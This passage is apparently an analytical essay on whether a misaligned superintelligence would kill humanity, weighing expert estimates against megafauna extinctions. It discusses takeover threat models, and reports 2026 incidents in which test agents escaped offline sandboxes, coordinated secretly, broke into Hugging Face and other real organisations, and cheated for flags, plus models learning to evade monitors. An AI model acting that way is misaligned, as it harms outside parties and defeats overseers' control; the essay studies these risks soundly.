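Yudkowsky illustrates the third step with money in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault can afford to send a stranger $77, but he will not do so unless he has a reason to.

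The first and fourth steps are weaker. If Soares's figure is right, burning all life on Earth would release less energy than the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second. That energy would hardly matter to an AI that controlled the Sun, though it might matter to one that still had only the Earth. As for rivals, a commenter on Soares's post pointed out that an advanced AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every living person using only a small share of its resources.

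An AI might also want only a modest amount of energy and stop once it had that much. Yudkowsky replies that a company whose AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel would consider that AI a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that persist with hard problems. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model found that the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. It got into the software running the test, started a new copy of the program, and made that copy output the answer. This is weak evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy, because o1 was only persisting at a task it had been given. Yudkowsky's better argument is that modest wants would keep people safe only if every superintelligence anyone ever built were easily satisfied.

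Soares's conclusion holds only if AIs don't care about people at all, so he says repeatedly that his post does not show that people will probably die. He does believe that AIs will be this indifferent, because he thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as giving it exactly the goals its makers intended. But he doesn't argue for this in the post.

### The price of sparing people

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. If an AI would give up so little by sparing people, even a tiny preference for keeping them alive would outweigh the gain from killing them.

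In Christiano's view, most of what an AI would lose by sparing people would come from delay. The fastest way to expand would wreck the human habitat, and avoiding that might slow an AI down by about a month. Delay matters to an AI with very large ambitions because the universe is expanding and galaxies keep moving permanently out of reach. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year, so a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion. Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth corresponds to a delay of five years to about two days.

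The table compares this with other ways of measuring the price. The figure for today's civilisation comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, commenting on Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*

| What the AI gives up | Share lost |
|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1 in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output |
| One year of expansion | 1 in 5 billion of the reachable universe |
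| One month of expansion | 1 in 60 billion of the reachable universe |
| One day of expansion | 1 in 1.8 trillion of the reachable universe |
| Everything civilisation uses now | 1 in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources |
| Power for eight billion human bodies, at 100 watts each | about 1 in 500 trillion of the Sun's output |

Whether slight concern for people is enough to protect them depends on how much an AI would lose by sparing them. Suppose an AI valued people's survival at a millionth of everything else it could achieve. If sparing them delayed it by a month, it would lose one part in 60 billion of everything else, so their survival would be worth about 60,000 times the loss. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example with rows of digits, slight concern was not enough because the agent would have had to give up two of its seven points to spare people.

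Christiano thinks some concern of this size is quite likely. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, respecting gods they doubt exist, or not killing strangers they hardly care about. He sees many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it.

He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at nearer 50% than 1%, mainly for reasons other than a general hunger for resources:

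- **Conflict between AIs.** Expanding a few days sooner gains AIs as a whole almost nothing, but it could win one of them a much larger share at the others' expense. Christiano thought this the most likely cause.
- **Weakness.** An AI that could barely defeat humanity might carry out threats, or kill people because it had no other reliable way to stop them resisting.
- **Other preferences.** An AI might want the Earth in particular as a site for computers, be too impatient to wait, or dislike people.

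If Christiano is right, an AI with overwhelming power and no rivals could be less dangerous to people than one strong enough to win but still forced to fight for its position. That would make P3 too simple, because under P3 a larger gap is always more dangerous.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. He also thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But such an AI might build an improved imitation of humans, which he counts as killing people. He compares this to conservationists who save a landscape but alter it to suit their own taste, perhaps by removing the suffering of wild animals.

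Christiano has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In his September 2026 *personal statement on joining the openai board*, he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He wrote that if people permanently lose control of superintelligence, "most people could die". This is consistent with his earlier view, as he never thought a takeover would be safe.

### Greenblatt's estimates

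In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power and estimates how many people would then die. He estimates that about half of those alive would die, on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their consent.

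| Cause | Estimated deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion makes the Earth unlivable | About 30% of people on average | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead or drastically changed | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | About 25% of people on average, if expansion has not already caused extinction | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds roughly another 25%, so he expects about half of all people to die overall.

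Greenblatt agrees with Soares that powerful AIs with no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industry. But he thinks there is an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive. They might care a little themselves, or they might expect somebody else to reward them for sparing people, such as an alien civilisation they meet later. He gives three ways in which a slight motive could fail:

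1. The AI is so impatient that even a month's delay seems expensive.
2. Several AIs are racing one another and cannot agree to slow down.
3. The AI does care slightly but never gets round to acting on it.

He gives these a combined 20% chance, so the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is 68% (0.85 × 0.8). After small adjustments for AIs that care a lot and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity.

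These numbers are judgements, and Greenblatt calls the topic very speculative, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on the 85%. One commenter on the post put that figure at no more than 15%. Using 15%, the multiplication gives 12%, and the chance that expansion kills most people rises to nearly 90% before the adjustments.

The commenter's main reason was that if an AI takes over, its training has already failed. Making an AI value people for their own sake would require its training to go very well, and training that went that well would probably have prevented the takeover. This is a good argument against counting on care that the AI's makers deliberately instilled. It is weaker against Christiano's idea that slight concern could arise by accident. Whether that would happen depends on how training shapes an AI's goals.

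### Slight concern and a slight share

Another objection to Greenblatt's argument is that caring slightly about something does not mean giving it a small share of one's resources. If peaches and apples cost the same, somebody who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI could prefer a universe with people in it to an otherwise identical one without them, and still never choose people over something it wanted more.

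The resources an AI would give up by leaving people alone are a tiny share of the total but a large absolute amount. The reachable universe contains at least a billion trillion stars, so one part in 60 billion is about 17 billion stars. The AI has to decide whether it values people more than whatever it could do with those stars.

A comment on Greenblatt's post imagines an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. This AI would delay its expansion by only about 20 minutes to save humanity, although the commenter thought it would slow down to avoid killing people. Killing all eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, as much as eight million stars are worth, and each year of delay would lose it about 200 billion stars.

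Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of concern, in which the AI will give up a billionth of its resources even after learning how large they are. He thinks this is fairly natural, since most people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, or exterminate aliens to take their planet. People seem willing to make a reasonable sacrifice to avoid killing, rather than comparing each victim with the best other use of the same matter.

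The dispute is therefore about the form of an AI's concern as well as its strength. If an AI cares only about how the whole universe turns out, and values every extra star as much as the last, people get little protection from the fact that sparing them would take few resources. If it respects the wishes of those who already exist, or gains less and less from each extra star, a very weak concern could be enough. Greenblatt's 85% has to refer to this second kind of concern, so it is a bolder estimate than it first appears.

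### Few deaths or almost everyone

The writer John Clark Levin agrees with parts of Greenblatt's approach but thinks an AI would probably kill either relatively few people or nearly all of them.

Levin's main reason is that people who saw machines boiling the oceans would fight back desperately, which would give an AI a reason to exterminate them even if it had not planned to. Billions would die while the rest survived only if the AI cared just enough to take over without killing people, but too little to mind killing billions later. Levin thinks few AIs would fall into that range.

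He also argues that societies hold up until their defences fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are full, and an army can protect civilians until it is defeated, after which massacres may follow. He also draws a comparison with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of the fatal ones, about half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill around a third or half of the passengers.

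Levin estimates a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a few in captivity. From these he calculates that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. That figure seems to leave out takeovers with few deaths, because the last two outcomes alone can produce it. If the middle outcome kills half of humanity on average, 29% plus half of 8% is 33%, and dividing that by the two outcomes' combined probability of 37% gives 89%. Including takeovers that leave nearly everyone alive, which fall within Levin's 63%, would lower the average.

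The airliner comparison adds little, because the physics of a crash has no obvious counterpart in a takeover. The argument about resistance is stronger, but human conquests often harmed a people without wiping them out, as happened to many of the indigenous peoples whom colonial powers defeated. But the conquerors often wanted labour, allies or trade, and few had the means to kill everyone, so an AI that needed nobody might not stop short of that.

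A commenter named Linch, replying to Hutchinson, took a view similar to Levin's, finding death rates below 5% or above 95% more plausible than 35%. In the same discussion, MacAskill thinks that if AI disempowered people, the human species would have a better than even chance of surviving past 2100, perhaps 80% or more. He argues that killing everyone would be wasteful and that only a few AIs would need to care a little about people for the species to survive. Greenblatt similarly gives a 75% chance of avoiding extinction, but most people could die even if the species survived.

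### Trading with ants

An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive if they were useful. The usual reply is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *We Don't Trade with Ants* that this reply is wrong about the reason.

Ants could do work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, mending cracks or keeping other insects off crops. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar. For $5 a day, a colony might clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, which is probably less than a human cleaner would charge. People could not get this work by force, since killing ants yields only some dirt and a few crumbs. The trade doesn't happen because nobody can explain the offer to the ants. Even a deal in which the ants left the kitchen in return for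 a plate of honey in the garden would benefit both sides.

AI systems can communicate with people, so this obstacle would not apply. Grace concludes that people might not become useless to AIs as easily as the comparison suggests, even if they lost all power. But she accepts that the comparison also fails in a less comforting way, because ants can do things that people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people can.

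At that point, Soares argues, a capable enough AI would take people apart and use the material to make a better trading partner. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply once there were cars. Americans kept more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Most of the remaining horses are kept because people like them, not because they are useful.

Economists have a well-known reason to expect trade even when one side is better at everything, called comparative advantage. Yudkowsky explains it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

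| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns | Total work without trade | Total work with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both products faster, but it still saves an hour by making extra buns and swapping 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. The calculation assumes that Sylvania survives and keeps its land. If Freedonia could seize that land and save more than an hour by using it, it would gain more from conquest than from trade. Yudkowsky notes that Europeans did not always find it more profitable to trade with Native Americans than to take their land.

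Usefulness therefore protects people only while an AI gains more from trade than from force. Grace's argument gives good reason to think this could last for some time after AI becomes powerful, especially if AIs need human allies. Promises could extend the protection, and MacAskill suggests that AIs might commit to sparing people to win their support. But an indifferent AI would keep such a promise only if breaking it would leave the AI worse off, for instance because other AIs would stop trusting it.

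### What people do for other species

People care somewhat about other species and have great power over them, so their behaviour is a partial test of what weak concern achieves. The world spends on the order of $100 billion a year on conservation, roughly a thousandth of its output. That share is about a million times the billionth that Christiano and Greenblatt discuss.

Conservation spending has saved some species. There were 22 California condors in 1982, and now there are more than 500. Southern white rhinos recovered from fewer than 100 at the end of the 19th century to more than 15,000. Conservationists have probably prevented a few dozen extinctions of birds and mammals since the early 1990s. None of these animals could have bargained for its survival, and most had little economic value, so they seem to have survived because people cared about them.

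Yet people have let other species die out, including the West African black rhinoceros, which Tegmark's article mentions. A 2006 survey of the Yangtze found no trace of the baiji, a river dolphin that had suffered from fishing gear, dams and shipping. No one wanted the dolphins gone, and many people wanted to save them.

Much of this failure occurs because saving every threatened species would require people to give up a good deal of farmland, timber and fish, which they need far more than a powerful AI would need a billionth of its resources. A society unwilling to give up that much for wildlife might still give up a trivial amount. So the loss of species to farming does not show that weak concern would fail to protect others when sparing them requires very little.

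Other extinctions are harder to explain in this way. Someone might have saved the Hawaiian chaff flower just by collecting seeds and planting them on another beach. Greenblatt concedes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of meeting tiny priorities that need few resources but are unrelated to their other work. He thinks an AI in the middle of a vast industrial expansion might do better. That is plausible, since it would have far more attention to spare and could hardly overlook the species that built it.

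When there are several powerful agents, the concern of one may not stop the others from causing harm. Mexico has banned the nets that drown the vaquita, a small porpoise in the Gulf of California, but people still set them illegally to catch a valuable fish, and only about ten vaquitas remain. Similarly, an AI that cared about people might not be able to save them from indifferent rivals it could not control.

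Conservation also aims mainly to preserve species and often does little for individual animals. In the 1980s biologists captured all the remaining wild California condors to breed them, and wildlife managers regularly shoot deer and elephants to keep their numbers down. An AI with this kind of concern for people might keep a few thousand of them in a shelter and regard the species as safe, while its factories made the Earth unlivable for everybody else.

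## Where people and AI differ from prey and hunters

People build AI, so they may have some say in what it values, which condors did not have with their keepers. The comparison with hunters and prey is inexact in several other ways too, and each difference affects a particular step of the argument. Some differences make people safer than mammoths were, and others make people less safe.

### Ants that could train humans

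Unlike mammoths, which did not make their hunters, people design, train and test AI systems, and can retrain or delete those that behave badly. This is an objection to P4, since a species that shapes a more capable agent has a chance to make it care about its makers.

One reply is that people may not know what to ask for. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests. He assumes that the humans obey, and describes seven versions of the arrangement through their memoirs.

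| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Everyday tasks, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | A disease destroys colonies, and the humans know no science that could help |
| 2. Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony | They breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside colonies in order to kill them |
| 3. Everyday tasks, with science in their spare time | They identify the fungus that is killing the ants but don't act on it |
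| 4. Give information only | They can warn of some predators but cannot explain infection |
| 5. Only things that ants would recognise as actions | They steer infected ants away but may not use an antifungal |
| 6. Anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | Humans fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants, who never leave the Earth |
| 7. Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council argues over what that is, and has some ants sent through space at nearly the speed of light |

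Conitzer concludes that many current approaches to alignment would fall short for an AI as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. In the usual stories about paperclips, people can at least see afterwards what they did wrong, but the ants could not understand what an anteater farm was even if somebody tried to explain it.

However, only the second version leaves the ants worse off than if there had been no humans. In four of the others, they die of a disease that humans didn't cause. The thought experiment is therefore weaker evidence that imperfect instructions would kill people than that people might get much less from a superintelligence than they hoped.

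Conitzer also accepts that the analogy fails because AI is "of our own creation", and suggests that many researchers have a lesser kind of AI in mind. Such a system might be vastly better than people at engineering, for example, without understanding everything better than they do. People could still follow much of what it did, so training and testing it would be more useful. AI systems in 2026 are closer to this kind.

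### What agents did when tests went wrong

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Each agent had to find a weakness in a program and use it to obtain a hidden piece of text. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

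The agents were trying to pass the test, and they broke into Hugging Face because they thought it might hold solutions. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating. They carried on because they had read that the test also checked how an agent had found its answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so none of this raised their scores.

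Some of the agents were not indifferent to the people affected. One reasoned that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" but might provide the solution. Another stopped because of a similar worry, then resumed when a different agent posted "GO", which it took as permission. Others refused to join in, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations while looking for flags. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the internet connected. Anthropic found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

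Three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued, in two cases reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The newest, a research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. This might mean newer models behave better, but three incidents in different circumstances are too few to establish a trend.

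The false instructions partly excuse Claude, but they don't explain a separate case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

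### Whether training produces concern or disregard

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two alignment failures in these cases. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that would require it to stop. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

The company suspected that flawed training had contributed, so it ran an experiment. It trained a model on 80 real training exercises that it could pass by cheating, then put the model in simulated situations like those of the summer. The model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several models that Anthropic had released, did not behave as badly in the cybersecurity simulations.

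This counts both for and against P4. Developers can make a model less reckless by removing training exercises that reward cheating, whereas mammoths could do nothing about hunters' motives. But developers can also make a model reckless by accident, and Anthropic admits that some flawed exercises still get past its checks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models'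 limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, people are safe from current models mostly because the capability gap in P3 does not yet exist. The evidence doesn't show that these models would be safe if they had a large advantage over people. Behavioural tests may also be unreliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment.

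The incidents don't show total indifference either. Companies ran these tests without their usual safeguards, and OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they had ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and software. Serious cases also seem to be rare. After Anthropic found a fourth incident, it searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). But in most of those transcripts the model probably had little opportunity to break into anything, so the rate among agents with a motive and an opportunity must be higher.

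These agents are best described as having some concern for others, which they often set aside when a task was hard. That is less alarming than the complete disregard in P4, but it gives little support to the hope that slight concern would protect people. The incidents are also an AI example of the weak conclusion, because the agents harmed real organisations without malice.

### Foresight and resistance

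A mammoth could flee or charge, but it could not learn what had happened to herds on another continent. People can foresee a danger that has never occurred, make laws about it and switch machines off. This is an objection to P3, the assumption that nothing limits what the stronger party takes.

People did react to the events of 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. OpenAI also began publishing reports of misaligned behaviour, starting with six in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee about the Hugging Face break-in and similar patterns across the industry (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

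But all this came after the damage. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the improvised message board. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the people who dealt with it did not realise what the messages meant. OpenAI later concluded that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it had no such monitors running on these tests in July. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its first review, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

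A more capable AI might also avoid alarming anyone. In *Domination*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick expects an AI that could dominate people to cause no obvious trouble for a long time, because trouble would provoke resistance. It might keep people content by giving them things they want. Butterick also expects it to be "brutally stupid" in most respects, so people would underestimate it. This is speculation, but people overlooked the importance of the message board for weeks, even though the agents using it were far from superintelligent.

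Resistance also depends on cooperation, and an AI company that holds back alone loses out to the rest, just as a hunter did. Anthropic argues that slowing down across the industry requires companies and governments to coordinate, with some means of verification.

Restraining AI developers should be easier than restraining the hunters would have been. A few companies build the most capable AI, using enormous data centres that governments can find and inspect. The hunters lived in hundreds of scattered bands, with no government and no way to check on one another. Restraining AI developers will get harder if many more companies and countries acquire similar systems.

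Resistance protects people best while they can still win. An AI that expects to lose a conflict has a reason to cooperate. But Levin argues that if it expects to win but suffer losses, the prospect of people fighting back may be its reason for killing them. So the ability to resist gives people an advantage over mammoths mainly if people use it early.

### How long AI will need people

AI still relies on people for its electricity and chips, as Richards and colleagues pointed out. Even an indifferent AI would therefore have a reason not to kill the people it relied on, which is an objection to the strong conclusion. This dependence doesn't refute P4, because an agent can need others, as brewers need yeast, without caring about them.

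Butterick thinks an AI would find it simplest to use people as its instruments, because they are plentiful and easy to manipulate online. On this view, the AI's dependence on them would protect their lives but not their freedom.

How long the protection would last depends on the slowest job to automate, so it is hard to predict. An AI that could design better chips would still need people if it could not mine copper or repair a power line. Research may be among the first kinds of work to be automated, since so much of it is done on computers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. Automated research could speed up the development of robots, but factories and mines would still take time to build after the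 designs were ready.

An AI's dependence on people could also protect only some of them. If it needed ten million workers to run its mines, power stations and chip factories, that would be about one person in 800. It would need many more people at first, because those workers would need farmers, doctors and teachers, but the number would shrink as machines took over more of the work.

The extinctions are a reason for people not to rely on being useful to AIs. Mammoths fed their hunters, but this did not save them when anyone could hunt them. If many AIs competed, each might benefit from a healthy human workforce without having any reason to help maintain it. A single AI in control of everything would be more like the owner of a herd, and could plan to keep people alive for as long as it needed them.

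### Hunger and goals

Hunters killed animals because they had to eat. An AI doesn't get hungry, and what it needs depends on its goals. The motives in P2 therefore don't apply to AI, and P4 requires some other reason for an AI to take what people live on.

The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with almost any goal would pursue general-purpose means. The Hugging Face incident is a small example. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access, passwords and information that might be useful to the group. Agents that already had their flags behaved rather like Bostrom's AI that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. The incident shows that current systems can pursue general-purpose means without being told to, but not that agents with almost any goal would, because these agents had similar training, some of which had rewarded this kind of behaviour.

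There is also a limit to how much people can eat, while an AI's goals need not have a similar limit. A band of 25 people needs about 60,000 kilocalories a day. An animal with three tonnes of meat and fat, at 2,000 kilocalories per kilogram, would feed the band for 100 days. If the 400 bands in the earlier invented example ate nothing else, they would eat about 1,460 such animals a year, fewer than the 1,750 the herd could replace if it bred as fast as modern elephants. Waste or a growing human population could raise the number killed.

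An AI might want far less than this or far more. In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an entry in an essay contest on AI risk, the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez gives examples of both. An AI that wanted to make the Earth a perfect sphere would probably end civilisation, while one that wanted to create art or exhaustively master the board game Go might hardly affect people.

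The second example is less reassuring than it seems, because Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the visible universe. An AI that wanted to master it exhaustively could use any amount of computing power, while one that only wanted to beat every opponent could stop much sooner. So the harm depends less on whether a goal sounds harmless than on whether the AI would ever stop seeking more resources.

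### Gradual exposure

Purens finds some hope in the survival of most of Africa's large animals, which evolved alongside hominins. People are also meeting AI gradually, starting with systems that they can switch off. If the African animals survived because they had time to adapt, then P3 is incomplete, and a capability gap is most dangerous when it opens suddenly.

In Africa, prey would have adapted through natural selection. Hominins became better hunters over perhaps two million years, and animals that were slow to flee left fewer young. For a species with 25 years between generations, that is about 80,000 generations. People can adapt much faster, because they can learn from a single incident and change their rules within weeks. After July, OpenAI began to require monitoring of all training and tests in which models at or above a certain capability level use tools.

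AI also changes much faster than hominins did. The four incidents Anthropic found happened between January and July 2026, and each involved a different version of Claude. By the time people have worked out how one model goes wrong, they may be using another. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

AI can also adapt to people's defences. If developers reward a model whenever a monitor flags nothing, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving well. Anthropic modified one of its monitors to avoid encouraging this. It also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its actual thinking.

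Experience with a weak AI may also be poor preparation for a strong one. African animals faced hunters who could already kill them, so selection favoured defences that worked against those hunters. But people are practising on systems that cannot yet defeat them. A method that catches a careless agent might fail against one that understands the method and has a reason to evade it.

African animals may have survived because disease kept human numbers low, rather than because they adapted to hunters. If so, the lesson for AI would be to limit how many powerful systems exist and what they can do, not to trust that society will adapt to them.

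### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

A powerful species can also affect a weaker one without driving it extinct. Brennan-Marquez argues that misaligned AI would probably not wipe out or subjugate people.

1. Agents with conflicting goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops. People and jellyfish can hurt each other but mostly keep apart, and few people ever think about plankton.
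2. Greater capability doesn't by itself change these odds. It makes it cheaper to destroy a rival, but it also makes it cheaper to avoid the rival or cooperate with it.

Brennan-Marquez adds that destroying a rival tends to get harder as the attack goes on, because desperate groups fight back in unexpected ways. Even criminal gangs rarely exterminate one another. Enemies can also cooperate. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young alone and catch rodents, which are easier to find near the monkeys.

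The second reason is a good answer to the claim that an AI would kill people simply because it could. Whether it did so would depend on what it gained and lost by each option, as in Christiano's calculation of what an AI would give up by sparing people. But this reasoning applies only to harm that an agent chooses as a way of dealing with a rival, not to side effects. Someone draining a marsh with a bulldozer may care no less about frogs than someone using a spade, but will kill more of them. Greater capability can increase this kind of harm even if it makes deliberate killing no more likely. Brennan-Marquez accepts that human indifference has been very bad for many rainforest species.

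How much danger an indifferent AI poses to people depends partly on which species people resemble. Plankton are safe from most human activities because they are tiny, numerous and live where people don't. Jellyfish are easy to avoid because they rarely have anything that people want. People are more like the megafauna, because they are large animals that occupy most of the habitable land and need much of it for food. An AI that wanted farmland for solar panels could not get it while avoiding the farmers who use it.

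The bee is a better model for cooperation, but it also shows its limits. People look after bees because nothing else pollinates crops as cheaply. Brennan-Marquez suggests that an AI might value people's senses, or want to learn from people about emotion and pleasure. An AI might also keep people in case they proved useful later. Each of these reasons would weaken once the AI had learned what it wanted to know or built a substitute.

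Brennan-Marquez also counts domestication as a good enough outcome, on the grounds that a pet cat no longer has to search for food. People in that position would be alive and perhaps comfortable, but they could not take back control, so by the usual definition this would be an AI takeover. The essay therefore gives better reasons to doubt extinction than to doubt the loss of control that Russell's gorilla problem describes.

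### Copies and refuges

Some differences make people's position worse than the mammoths'. In Alroy's simulation, the number of hunters doubled every 42 years, and real hunters had to grow up before they could hunt. A company can copy a trained AI as fast as it can find computers to run it on, and every copy begins with the same skills. In the hunting equation, this would be like multiplying E, the total hunting effort, within days instead of centuries. P3 is then easier to satisfy, because agents that each have a modest advantage could have an overwhelming one together.

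Copies can also share what they learn almost immediately. When one agent in the Hugging Face incident found a way past a barrier, it could post the method for the others to use. OpenAI expects attackers who use AI to work faster, on a larger scale and with better coordination than human attackers. So far the coordination is imperfect. The agents in the incident got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to pause. The supply of computers also limits how many copies can run, and people can control that supply.

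Prey could sometimes survive in places hunters had not yet reached, as Steller's sea cows did until 1741. An AI working through computer networks could act on every inhabited continent at once. If its industry overheated the planet or changed the air, nowhere on the surface would be safe.

People would be much harder to exterminate than sea cows were. There are eight billion people, living in almost every climate, and they can eat and store many different foods. Some communities could survive the collapse of electricity and trade, although most people in cities would be in serious danger. So human extinction would probably require either a change to the whole environment or a deliberate effort to find the survivors.

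Those survivors would recover slowly, because people also breed slowly. If 10,000 were left and their numbers grew by 2% a year, they would take nearly 700 years to reach eight billion again, assuming the AI left them enough land.

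## How far the extinctions should change an estimate of AI risk

Hunters and AI systems differ too much for anyone to read a probability of human extinction directly from the fossil record. People estimating the danger still use the record for different purposes, since a past case can prove that something is possible, supply a frequency for predicting the next case, or illustrate a mechanism.

### Proof, frequency and mechanism

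One well-supported case, such as the moa, is enough to prove that an agent without malice can exterminate a species. Someone who already accepts that hungry sailors could wipe out the sea cow therefore has little reason to become more worried about AI after learning about the mammoths.

Estimating a frequency from the extinctions requires much more. An insurer can price fire insurance because it counts all the houses, including those that never burned. Similarly, a forecaster has to choose a set of cases, called a reference class, without regard to how they turned out. The forecaster also has to count the survivors as well as the extinctions, work out how many of the extinctions people caused, and explain why AI belongs with these cases.

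A case can illustrate a mechanism only if it is well understood and the same steps are possible with AI. In the hunting models, people could exterminate one kind of prey because they could live on another, and an AI economy that no longer needed workers would be in a similar position. The number of extinct species doesn't matter for this purpose, so one well-documented case like the moa is more useful than dozens of poorly dated ones.

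*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, an essay by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, uses history to examine how often catastrophes happen and what causes them. Steinhardt counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, or about a 2% chance per year. All were wars, famines or epidemics, and none was the direct result of a new technology. Steinhardt then asks why most predators don't exterminate their prey. Those that do have usually met animals with no evolved defences and, like the hunters in the models, have other food. People could also coordinate, use tools and live almost anywhere. Steinhardt thinks AI shares several of these features, since it can copy itself, adapt quickly and learn to coordinate. These similarities are a reason to worry more about AI than about most new technologies, but they don't give a probability.

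### Freitas-Groff's priors

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) tries to calculate priors for the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that surpasses people at most kinds of thinking. Priors are estimates to start from before considering arguments specific to AI. The report bases them on reference classes that include asteroids and other threats to humanity, past inventions, faulty products, and the power of governments and companies. It gives the most weight to the arrival of a species much more capable than those already present.

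For that class, estimates of the share of other species that die out within 50 years range from 0 to 67%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69%, and their weighted geometric mean is 0.524%, about 13 times lower.

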